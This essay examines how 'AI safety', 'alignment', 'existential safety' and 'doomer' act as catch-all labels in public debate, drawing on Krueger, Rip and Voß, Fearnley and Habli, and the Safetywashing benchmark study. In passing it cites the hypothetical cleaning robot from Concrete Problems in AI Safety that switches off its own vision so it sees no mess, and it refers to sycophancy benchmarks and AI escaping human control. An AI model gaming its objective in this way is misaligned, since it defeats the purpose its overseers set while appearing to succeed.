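# "AI safety" and "AI doom" as catch-all labels in public debate

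## What the labels name and whom they group together

"AI safety" commonly refers to work meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. "AI doom" refers to the worst such harm, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems, and a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well cause it. In public debate, people use all three terms far more loosely. A politician or an investor may apply them to philosophers who write about extinction, auditors who look for racial bias in hiring software, artists with a copyright claim, the policy staff of an AI company or the neighbors of a planned data center, and may treat all these people as one group. Terms used this broadly are umbrella labels, which are single names for many activities, people or concerns that could each be named separately.

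David Krueger, a computer scientist and former Cambridge professor, spent six months helping to establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger (2026) imagines future historians trying to follow today's arguments about AI. They would find AI ethics researchers, who study bias, privacy, labor and other social harms, hating AI safety people because they mistake them for accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few restraints. They would also find accelerationists hating the safety people because they mistake them for ethicists. The safety people, meanwhile, want to be friends with both groups. Krueger is one of the safety people himself and gives no numbers, so we can't tell from his sketch how common either mistake is.

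### The groups

Krueger's own group has the narrowest aim. It works on existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control. This work includes both research and campaigning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lays out twenty-nine directions for technical study, including ways to shut a system down, or hand its task back to people, that would work across different kinds of systems. As part of the campaigning, Krueger initiated the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of 2023, and his new non-profit, Evitable, aims to organize the public against the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

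Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to want what its makers or users want, and an engineer can work on it well without having an opinion about human extinction. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (Krueger, 2026) explains the problem using GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not follow instructions. It could translate "apple" into French, but users had to know to list a few fruits with their translations and leave the last translation blank. Further training taught such models to act as though they wanted to do what the user asked, which made them into products.

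Safety engineers come from older fields. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes one branch, the control of robots and other machines that work among people, which draws on aerospace and accident analysis. In a typical project, engineers model a person near the machine as a disturbance with known limits, calculate every state the machine could then reach, and prove that none of those states involves a collision.

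In the same account, AI ethics developed around decisions about people. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, drew attention to racial inequalities in software that American courts used in pretrial detention decisions, and brought many researchers to the subject. They disagree on what fairness requires. Some want similar people to receive similar treatment, others want equal acceptance or error rates across groups, and some of these criteria are incompatible. Dean and colleagues find no common origin for AI ethics, AI safety and the engineering of machines among people. They advise readers not to take the three names too seriously, since nearly everyone in all three fields agrees that a good system should be both safe and fair.

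AI governance is the study and making of rules for AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how social and political scientists joined the researchers who worry about existential risk. It gives publication norms as an example of governance work. These are conventions that would keep potentially dangerous models from spreading.

The labels cover some people who would seldom describe their own work as AI safety. Content moderators decide what users of an internet platform may post, usually in departments called "trust and safety", and their routine work includes matching uploaded pictures against a database of known child-abuse images. Residents who oppose a data center argue about water, noise and electricity bills, often before a local board that votes on land use, and they can win the vote without any change to an AI model.

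*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the two research communities that Krueger sets against each other, using 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, most of them collected from laboratories and individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers with risks that more capable systems may bring. Both sets raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The study sorted the papers by source before comparing them, so it takes the two labels as given. It also records the caricatures that safety researchers are all strong longtermists, for whom the far future outweighs nearly everything else, and that AI ethics is only about fairness in algorithms.

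In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, based on 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. That figure seems to describe only specialists, because it agrees exactly with the separate shares they give for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if the count leaves out every author whose papers matched keywords from both fields. Such authors made up 51% of those with two or more papers, so the gap between specialists is wide but many researchers work in both fields. Writers also disagree about whether safety or alignment is the broader term. Roytburg and Miller treat safety and ethics as two tracks of alignment research, whereas Krueger treats alignment as one part of existential safety.

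### The names, from "Friendly AI" to "doomer"

The oldest name in the series is "Friendly AI." Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Burden and colleagues recount that he called an AI friendly if its actions were on the whole good for humanity. The institute later shifted its focus from building such a system to the dangers any such system would pose, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the subject to a wide audience.

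"AI safety" came next. Krueger dates its adoption to around 2015 and sees it as an effort to make concern about extinction respectable by using a name that also covered preventing self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). *Concrete Problems* deals with accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behavior caused by the poor design of real systems.

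Olah and Dario Amodei, who helped write that paper, gave an explanation at the time that differs from Krueger's. When the paper came out in June, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that earlier discussion had mostly been "very hypothetical and speculative," and that he wanted to ground it in machine learning research. That August, Conn (2016) brought Amodei together with Seth Baum, the head of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in *Transcript*. Amodei traced his interest to systems that break in unexpected ways, such as a speech recognizer that does well with unaccented American speakers and terribly with accents, or the Google photo software that had labeled people of color as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could test now, and he called his difference with them "more tactical."

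This bears out part of Krueger's account. The paper did win the subject attention from people who had dismissed it. Amodei said that Oren Etzioni, a vocal skeptic about long-term AI risk, had praised the paper, and Baum liked a message that could "resonate across seemingly disparate audiences." MIT Technology Review saw Google as looking for a middle way between speculation about superintelligence and the experts who thought such speculation harmful. There is less support for Krueger's account of the motive. Olah and Amodei discuss method, and neither mentions wanting to make fears of extinction more respectable. People seldom announce such a wish, so their silence is weak evidence against it, and Krueger is in any case describing a whole community's choice of name, which he dates to before the paper. His reading is plausible, but it is one participant's interpretation.

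In that conversation, Amodei also said he disagreed with "the AI safety community," by which he meant the people worried about Bostrom's extreme scenarios. He was the first-named author of a paper with "AI Safety" in its title. So in 2016 one speaker could use the name broadly for a research topic and narrowly for a group of people he stood somewhat apart from.

"Alignment" was gaining ground in the same period. Christiano (2016) titled a note that November *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, which shows that all three names were in use at once. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" for technical work on extinction risk, and that it was more specific. Alignment then became an everyday engineering task with the arrival of language models, and many researchers began to use the word for getting a chatbot to do what people ask.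 One of them recently told Krueger that he works on alignment and not on "that crazy safety stuff," though Krueger thinks the same man might have said the opposite five years earlier.

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger distinguished "existential safety" from both safety and ethics. They defined safety problems as those that threaten people's bodies or property, as a self-driving car can, and ethics as covering matters such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Solutions to safety problems may or may not carry over to far more powerful systems, and ethical problems could become matters of survival if such systems came to govern much of the world. Krueger says that people popularized "AI existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety". As evidence of that dilution, he cites Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the UK institute, who called himself an AI safety researcher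 but not an existential safety researcher. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Rob Bensinger, who thought "AGI existential safety" was the most popular of the relatively unambiguous terms. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.

Researchers coined most of these names for one another. "P(doom)" also began among researchers, as half-joking shorthand, and reached the newspapers in 2023. It means a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, and is written like P(A), the probability of an event A. Nobody has fixed what counts as doom or by what date, so two people who give the same number may be predicting different outcomes over different periods. Krueger told Mattila that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. That implies a p(doom) above one half if they don't, but giving only the number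 would leave out that condition.

"Doomer" is older and comes from outside AI. In the 2000s, internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production would begin to fall, used it for someone who expected industrial society to collapse as a result. Some forum members applied it to themselves. It later spread to people who think it is too late to stop climate change, and around 2018 an internet cartoon showed the doomer as a despairing young man in a knit cap. By April 2023 the word was being used in debates about AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applies it to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Tristan Harris, a critic of social media who had begun lecturing on AI; Yudkowsky; and the open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training powerful systems. Many earlier doomers had given up, whereas these people were running a company, giving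 lectures and calling for government action.

### Three distinctions

A label refers to certain people or activities and conveys an attitude toward them. Mattila's headline presents Krueger as an "AI Safety Expert," and Krueger titled a series of recollections *Diary of a Doomer*. Both labels refer to the same man, who believes AI may end humanity, and neither is evidence for or against that belief. But the headline invites trust, since hardly anyone is against safety, while "doomer" suggests gloom or hysteria.

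It also matters who applies the label. Krueger's community adopted "AI safety" for itself, and Gal accepted the name for his own different purposes. Others apply it from outside. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* calls several overlapping circles, including effective altruists and longtermists, the "AI safety epistemic community," and observes that people refer collectively to a different set of researchers, activists and critics as the "AI ethics" community. "Doomer" is more familiar as a label imposed by others. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the rhetoric of AI doomers "dangerous and unethical" in a remark that Techdirt quotes with approval. Krueger wryly applies the word to himself, which makes it less of an insult, but he has not agreed to be grouped with Altman.

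The last distinction is between a broad category and a bundle. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define a very broad category, in which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. An audit of court software qualifies, and so does a method for shutting down a rogue agent. A shoddy audit wouldn't discredit the shutdown method, just as a botched operation doesn't discredit psychiatry even though surgery and psychiatry are both medicine. Bundling means treating everything under one label as a single target, so that praise or blame for one thing passes to the rest. A company that improved its hate-speech filter and took credit for "AI safety" in general would be bundling in its own favor. Both mistakes in Krueger's sketch would be hostile bundling, since the safety researcher is held responsible for the accelerationist's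 views in one case and the ethicist's in the other.

"Doomer" is a clearer example. The Techdirt writer complains that in a few days "we went from" a forced six-month pause to the bombing of data centers. The open letter demanded the pause. The bombing is a hostile summary of a magazine essay by Yudkowsky, who thought the letter did not go far enough. Presenting the two as one escalating story holds his airstrikes against thousands of signatories who never asked for them. Elsewhere the same writer distinguishes between people with some care, accusing Altman of using fear to sell a product, but Harris and Yudkowsky of making fear itself the product. A reader can check each of these accusations against the person it concerns.

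## How a field's own members widen its name

People who work on AI did much of the widening of "AI safety" themselves, often hoping that a broader name would bring allies, money or government attention. Scientists in other fields have done the same. In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, Rip and Voß (2013) studied two earlier cases, nanotechnology and sustainability research, and described the steps by which such names take hold. They use "umbrella term" only for a name that links a collection of research to something the public wants, so that a funding agency can support all of it at once.

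### From proposal to institution

An umbrella term starts as a fragile proposal. A few scientists, or sometimes officials looking for something worth funding, suggest that several lines of research belong together and bear on a public problem. Rip and Voß compare this to a sales pitch, which others can still ignore. The scientists supply research and adjust their vocabulary to the political agenda, while ministries and funding agencies need a recognized problem to justify their budgets. If both sides settle on the same name, supply and demand "clinch," and funding begins under that name.

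Programs, journals, institutes and degree courses follow. As more people try to join, they argue over what belongs at the center of the field and what falls outside it. By then researchers can't avoid the term, or would lose out if they did, because it appears on the grants they need. Their sponsors also start to ask for the benefits that the name led them to expect.

Nanotechnology went through the same process. Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974, and in the 1980s Eric Drexler and his Foresight Institute used it for a vision of manufacturing with molecules. Most researchers didn't need the word and were happy to call their work materials science or chemistry. When the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope won a Nobel Prize in 1986, neither the press release nor their lecture mentioned nanotechnology, though histories of the field now list the prize as a highlight.

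The broader meaning of "nanotechnology" was settled in 2000, when President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. An adviser at the US National Science Foundation had brought several government agencies together in 1997, and a working group had spent the next year on a common plan. After the announcement, other governments raced to match American spending. Institutes put "nano" in their names, and the number of nano-journals that publishers had launched rose from 18 by 1998 to 165 by 2010. In the new mainstream, it became common to dismiss Drexler's molecular manufacturing as science fiction. He replied that the mainstream's work was superficial and his own was the real thing, but he lost the argument.

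By the late 2000s, the sponsors wanted results. A Dutch research consortium had described its themes as basic research with some possible applications, but its successor had to relate much of its work to energy, water, health and food. It also came under political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on research related to possible risks.

Sustainability research never settled in this way. After a United Nations commission made "sustainable development" famous in 1987, scientists proposed several names for the research it seemed to call for, including "global change research," "Earth system science" and, from 2001, "sustainability science." Each name found some sponsors, and some researchers relabeled what they were already doing, but no single announcement brought them all together. In 2012 funders and scientists launched a joint program whose title combined the competing names, "Future Earth: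 research for global sustainability." Rip and Voß point to a difficulty that nanotechnology did not have, which is that a sustainable planet benefits everyone, whoever pays, while a government could fund nanotechnology for its own country's benefit.

### "AI safety" on the way to Bletchley

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* looks like a fragile proposal. Amodei and colleagues presented problems that machine learning researchers already recognized, such as a system's unreliability in unfamiliar conditions, as one subject. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the fastest route, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. They expected research on such accidents to help against both short-term and long-term risks, which gave people with different worries a reason to support it.

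*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is unclear about how wide the field is. Its introduction sets privacy, security, fairness and economics aside as another class of problem, but near the end it lists privacy, fairness and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety." The paper avoids speculation about superintelligence, yet *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) names it as the landmark paper of a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence.

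Demand from governments came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Brigitte Nerlich, in Making Science Public's *AI safety* (2024), traced the phrase through a news database and found that English-language coverage exploded shortly afterwards. Britain announced a summit on AI safety for November 2023, and people who had worked under other names now had a reason to want to be included. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, asked the government to adopt an "expansive" definition. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, report that the institute counted four kinds of harm:

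- accidents, among which it placed both self-driving car crashes and discriminatory hiring software
- misuse by bad actors
- structural harms, such as the erosion of democratic institutions
- "upstream" harms, such as poor working conditions for people who help to make AI systems

The summit, held at Bletchley Park, came closer than any other event to establishing the term "AI safety". Twenty-eight governments agreed to a joint declaration. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute the same month, and the United States launched its own in February 2024. According to Fearnley and Habli, a discussion paper for the summit divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and counted bias and disruption to labor markets among the societal harms.

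The Bletchley Declaration covered both catastrophe and human rights, so readers could each find something in it to like or dislike, and they disagreed about whether it was too broad or too narrow. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023) that it stretched "safety" from avoiding catastrophe to securing human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun." In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment’ or largely symbolic* (2024), he called the result "a highly unstructured list of concerns." In City AM's *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*, technology experts attacked the same text as alarmist and limited. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed it as international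 consensus that advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm. A writer in The Conversation had worried that "safety" would turn regulation into a set of technical problems for experts, but found this "somewhat misplaced" once the declaration appeared.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Semafor that Britain had tried to narrow safety to technical issues in future advanced AI (Albergotti 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*). However, the British institute's own list of safety-relevant concerns, quoted by Fearnley and Habli, includes biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

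"AI safety" has gone some way toward the last of Rip and Voß's steps. Albergotti writes that the American institute's mandate ran from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills, so officials had built the wide meaning into an institution. But the name has been easier to drop than "nanotechnology." Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and some observers took this as a sign that it would not work on bias. "Alignment" and "existential safety" are also in use, so the field looks closer to sustainability research, where sponsors paid for the work but nobody settled the name.

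### Concept creep

Rip and Voß explain why people gather under a name. Fearnley and Habli, who work on safety at the University of York, use the idea of concept creep to ask what happens to the name's meaning. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in 2016 to describe the gradual widening of concepts related to harm.

Bullying is one of Haslam's examples. In the 1970s the word referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. People later applied it to milder behavior, including unintentional or one-off acts, a change he calls vertical creep. They also applied it to new kinds of cases, such as shunning, online abuse and the conduct of adults at work, a change he calls horizontal creep. Either kind of creep can draw attention to overlooked suffering, but it can also make the worst cases seem less serious.

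Fearnley and Habli measure the widening of "AI safety" against the definition of safety used in safety science, the discipline behind safety assessments of aircraft, power stations and other hazardous systems. This definition counts a system as safe if it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. They chose this definition because many researchers regard AI safety as an extension of safety science, international engineering standards already use it, and it is clear enough to compare other uses against.

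From there, Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep toward systemic injustice, such as biased lending decisions or damage to democracy, and toward existential risk. They also find vertical creep in what counts as harm to health. Safety engineers have traditionally counted death, injury and severe psychological damage. Researchers now propose safety tests for a chatbot's effect on its users' emotional wellbeing, and the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems that cause psychological harm. Fearnley and Habli attribute the widening mainly to the technology. Older control systems followed fixed rules within a single plant or vehicle, while a chatbot can hold intimate conversations with millions of people.

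Their finding depends a good deal on what "AI safety" is taken to have meant originally. Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used the term for catastrophic risks, and that people who studied bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields. The 2021 definition in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* fits his account. If the term originally meant existential safety, existential risk isn't an addition, but ordinary engineering accidents are. Systemic injustice and emotional wellbeing are still additions, and they are further from the original meaning than they would be otherwise.

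The vertical creep and half of the horizontal creep therefore remain after the change. Fearnley and Habli's explanation, that the creep is "a direct consequence of technological advancement," holds up less well, because people were using "AI safety" for extinction risk years before the chatbots the two describe. According to Krueger, those people chose the name because it was respectable.

Even on Fearnley and Habli's own baseline, extinction is hard to class as horizontal creep, because it consists of deaths, which safety engineers have always counted. They answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value and meaning. Those losses are new to safety science, but they make only part of existential risk an example of horizontal creep. AI also can't be the whole cause of the vertical creep they found, because system safety itself had "more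 recently" begun to include damage to psychological wellbeing, as Habli (2024) noted in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*.

Nelson proposes a third starting point. She told Albergotti that university researchers and the trust-and-safety teams of technology companies did the foundational work, that their definition was always broad, and that the narrow one came later. *Concrete Problems* gives her a little support by listing related problems, but it also states that public discussion often used "AI safety" for accident risk. Albergotti's recollection that the fields were separate also counts against her account. She may well be right that people studied these harms early, but it is less likely that many of them called their work AI safety at the time.

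Fearnley and Habli compare definitions and quotations but do not measure how usage changed from year to year, so their evidence is better for showing that two fields use "safety" differently than for dating a change within either one. Bias, injustice and everyday emotional harm came under "AI safety" from outside, whether the term's starting point is taken to be engineering or existential risk.

### Too many harms under one name

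Tasioulas and Albergotti both think the wide meaning gives one field too much to do. Albergotti compares AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check every product for safety and cut carbon emissions. He doubts that any agency or profession could do so much. He also fears that work on preventing bioweapons could suffer politically if voters came to associate it with arguments about the ethnic diversity of computer-generated pictures.

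Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti, "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes," and guessed that the field might have reached "maximum safety coverage." Yudkowsky wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use it to lend fairly, because the two problems call for different thinking.

Albergotti's comparison is stronger as a criticism of an institution with an impossible mandate, which the American institute may have been, than as a criticism of a broad term. "Health" covers surgery, sewage and school lunches, but nobody expects surgeons to inspect sewers. A broad name does damage when officials make one team responsible for everything it covers, or when a "safety" budget lets them move money between problems without saying so.

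The main argument for breadth is that harms interact. Fearnley and Habli expect people who assess many risks together to see how one contributes to another, and where reducing one makes another worse. As examples of the second problem, Habli warns against safety measures that restrict personal freedom without good reason or entrench existing inequalities. The first problem can arise in medicine, where a diagnostic system trained on records that underrepresent some patients may miss their illnesses, so that its bias causes physical injury. An engineer counting only injuries, or an auditor counting only unequal error rates, would see only part of the failure.

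This is a good reason for the engineer and the auditor to work together, but a weaker reason to give their work a single name, since they could cooperate just as well under two. It also applies less to harms that seldom overlap. Someone testing whether a model can help design a pathogen would learn little from a test of its lending decisions, and Yudkowsky's example was of this kind.

Fearnley and Habli's second benefit concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry developed them more than sixty years ago. Because "safety" covers so many possible harms, the writer of a safety case has to state which ones it covers, how the developers reduced them and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. That would be useful, but the benefit comes from naming the harms, as Aguirre advises.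 The broad meaning of "safety" only makes the need to name them more obvious.

Fearnley and Habli list quarrels within the field as one drawback. Some researchers on safe and responsible AI do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, the movements connected with existential risk, while others object to including social justice. Another drawback is that vague boundaries make it harder to decide who is responsible for a harm and which methods suit it. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Habli had been less neutral the year before, when he wrote that AI safety should be "both expansive and specific."

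### Safetywashing

A loose name also makes it easier to claim credit for progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as safety progress. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism comes from inside the field. They tested whether benchmarks, the sets of questions or tasks used to score AI models, measure any aspect of safety that doesn't improve anyway as models become more capable.

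The researchers first gathered the scores of several dozen language models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of these scores along which the models differed most. This combination, which served as each model's capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation among models trained to chat. They also ranked the models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means abler models tend to do worse on safety. The researchers called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

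| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used in research on supervising AI; tests understanding of long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Does not repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
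| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. A company could therefore raise those scores by training a bigger model, and then announce that the model was safer.

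The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the error in the model's stated confidence to a term that shrinks as the model answers more questions correctly. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of the confidence error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

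The three main benchmarks for bias, a subject that came into AI safety from outside, all had low correlations with general ability. Benchmarks for alignment with human preferences and for the supervision of very capable AI, which are much closer to the field's older concerns, were among the most strongly correlated with it. These results suggest that concept creep is not to blame for safetywashing, and going back to a narrow definition of AI safety would not fix the problem.

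The study identifies opportunities for safetywashing but does not measure how often anyone takes them. Ren and colleagues suggest three causes, though they have no figures for any of them. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe their work as safety to please grantmakers. They name one company, Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure. The benchmark's makers had included that part as a reading-comprehension check, and it correlated with ability at 76.8%.

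An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whether the cause is safety research or more computing power. Ren and colleagues object to counting it as progress in safety research, and they add that the same growth in ability brings more knowledge of weapons. Their figures cover models from 2024 and earlier. New training methods could change the results, so they recommend rechecking the benchmarks as methods change.

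### Motte-and-bailey

The second abuse occurs in argument, when someone advances a contested claim, retreats to one that is easier to defend when challenged, and returns to the contested claim once the challenger has gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this to the motte and bailey of a medieval castle. The motte was a mound with a tower on it, easy to defend but unpleasant to live in, and the bailey was the more comfortable enclosure below.

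The label "AI safety" can cover two claims with different levels of support. Almost everyone accepts that AI systems should not harm people, but far fewer accept that extinction is likely enough for governments to stop companies from training more powerful models. A campaigner could ask for that halt, answer an objection with "surely you're not against safety," and then count the objector's agreement that safety matters as support for the halt.

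To show that someone has done this, a critic must show that the same speaker made both claims and used the one that is easier to defend to protect the other. It isn't enough that two people use "safety" in different senses. Krueger's stated motive for his community's choice of name comes close, but choosing a respectable name is not the same as defending one claim with another. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues argued for research on accidents on its own merits and didn't go on to ask for anything that depended on claims about extinction.

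Some people make the reverse accusation, that others use the goal of preventing catastrophe, which is easier to defend, to protect more contested aims from criticism. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti that a "purposeful confusion of terms" lets advocates of diversity shelter behind the effort to save civilization. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on bias were broadening every word for anti-extinction work "in an effort to kill" that work. Neither man cited anyone switching between the two meanings. Nelson, an obvious target for both men, argued in *Science*, in an article with the philosopher Seth Lazar, that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Her critics may think that definition too broad, but she states and defends it openly.

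## How opponents put unlike critics under one name

Opponents of a movement can also widen its name. Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist campaigning against what he called critical race theory, publicly explained how he was doing this. The phrase had mostly referred to work by American legal scholars, including Derrick Bell and Kimberlé Crenshaw, on how laws that look neutral can keep racial inequality in place. On March 15, 2021, Rufo wrote on Twitter that his side had established this "brand" in the public conversation. He said it would turn toxic "as we put all of the various cultural insanities under that brand category." He wanted people to read "something crazy in the newspaper" and immediately think of critical race theory. His side would use the name to "annex the entire range of cultural constructions that are unpopular with Americans."

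That summer he told The New Yorker that "woke" was too broad and too easily brushed aside, but that critical race theory was "the perfect villain." He applied the name to diversity training in government offices, school lessons and much else. Some of these uses were defensible, because footnotes in the training materials led back, through popular books on racism, to the legal scholars. But his stated test for adding something was that Americans disliked it, and a school lesson can be unpopular without drawing on Derrick Bell's work.

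Rufo's plan has four steps that recur in arguments about AI. Someone groups largely unrelated objections and defines them by something they supposedly all oppose, such as progress or national strength. The least popular objector then comes to represent the whole group, and the others have to answer for that person. Nobody in the AI cases below announced such a plan, so we can judge them only by what they wrote and said.

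### Why the grouping works

In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe explained how a shared enemy makes different things look alike. In a colonized country, for example, the colonizers' clothes, language, skin color and customs have little in common, but to the colonized people each comes to represent the foreign power. Laclau and Mouffe called such a series a chain of equivalence. They hoped the left would build one by linking the demands of feminists, anti-racists and workers against a common opponent. In *On Populist Reason* (2005), Laclau added that one link often comes to represent the whole chain. The Polish trade union Solidarity began with the demands of workers in Gdańsk, and its name came to stand for general opposition to the regime.

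An opponent can also build such a chain from outside. The people in it then don't choose their supposed enemy or who represents them, and the opponent has a strong incentive to pick a representative who will embarrass them.

Blame then spreads along the chain through guilt by association. The US Supreme Court explained what is wrong with this in *Schneiderman v. United States* (1943), after the government tried to revoke the citizenship of William Schneiderman, a Communist Party official, because of what the party taught. Justice Frank Murphy wrote for the majority that "beliefs are personal and not a matter of mere association," and that people who join a party notoriously don't accept its whole platform. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the philosopher Douglas Walton classed guilt by association as a kind of personal attack. The attacker goes from a person's link with a bad group to the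 person's bad character, and from there to rejecting the person's argument. The last step fails even if the group is as bad as the attacker thinks, because a person's associations don't affect whether their argument is sound. Unlike Schneiderman, many people whom opponents call doomers haven't joined any group.

People may also group unlike critics together without meaning to, since they tend to see outsiders as more alike than they are. George Quattrone and Edward Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers videotapes of a student making a small choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. They told some viewers that he attended their own university and others that he attended the rival one. The viewers then guessed how many of his fellow students would choose as he did. Viewers generalized more readily from his choice to the whole student body when they thought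 he attended the other university.

In a related finding about politics, *The Parties in Our Heads* (Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood, 2018) reports that Americans guessed on average that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. They also guessed that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when about 6% were. In both cases people associated the party with a conspicuous minority of its members. Neither study was about AI, but an investor who keeps hearing about extinction could easily overestimate how many of AI's critics expect it.

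### Four critics compared

The table describes four imaginary people whom a politician might call "anti-AI."

| Critic | Harm alleged | Remedy wanted | Evidence that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction researcher | Future AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone | A halt to training more powerful models until someone can show how to control them | Proof that people can control systems far abler than themselves, or that nobody can build such systems |
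| Bias auditor | A hiring program rejects Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones | The employer fixes the program or drops it | A fair test in which equally qualified applicants get the same results |
| Data-center neighbor | A planned site will raise her electricity bill and keep her awake | The local board refuses permission, or the company pays for new power lines and quieter fans | Binding electricity rates that protect her, and noise readings from similar sites |
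| Copyright claimant | A company copied her novel without permission to train a model | Payment for the copying | Records showing that the company never copied it or had a license, or a ruling that the copying was lawful |

Suppose the utility shows that the neighbor's bill will stay the same, and engineers find that nobody could hear the fans from her bedroom. Her argument fails, but the company has still copied the novel, the hiring program still rejects the same applicants, and nobody has learned anything about controlling future systems. A politician who announced that AI's critics were wrong would be combining four people's claims into a single claim that none of them made, and that is false if any part of it is false.

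The remedies differ too. Paying the novelist would not help a rejected job applicant. The extinction researcher might be glad if the neighbor blocked a data center, because fewer data centers would slow the training of large models, but the neighbor would be just as happy if the company built it in the next county.

Some of these critics oppose one another. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of catastrophe, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over pirated books. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) counts that settlement among the reasons Anthropic has "no business lecturing America" about responsible AI. Wilcox uses the writers' copyright complaint against the warning of catastrophe, which would be hard to explain if both belonged to one movement.

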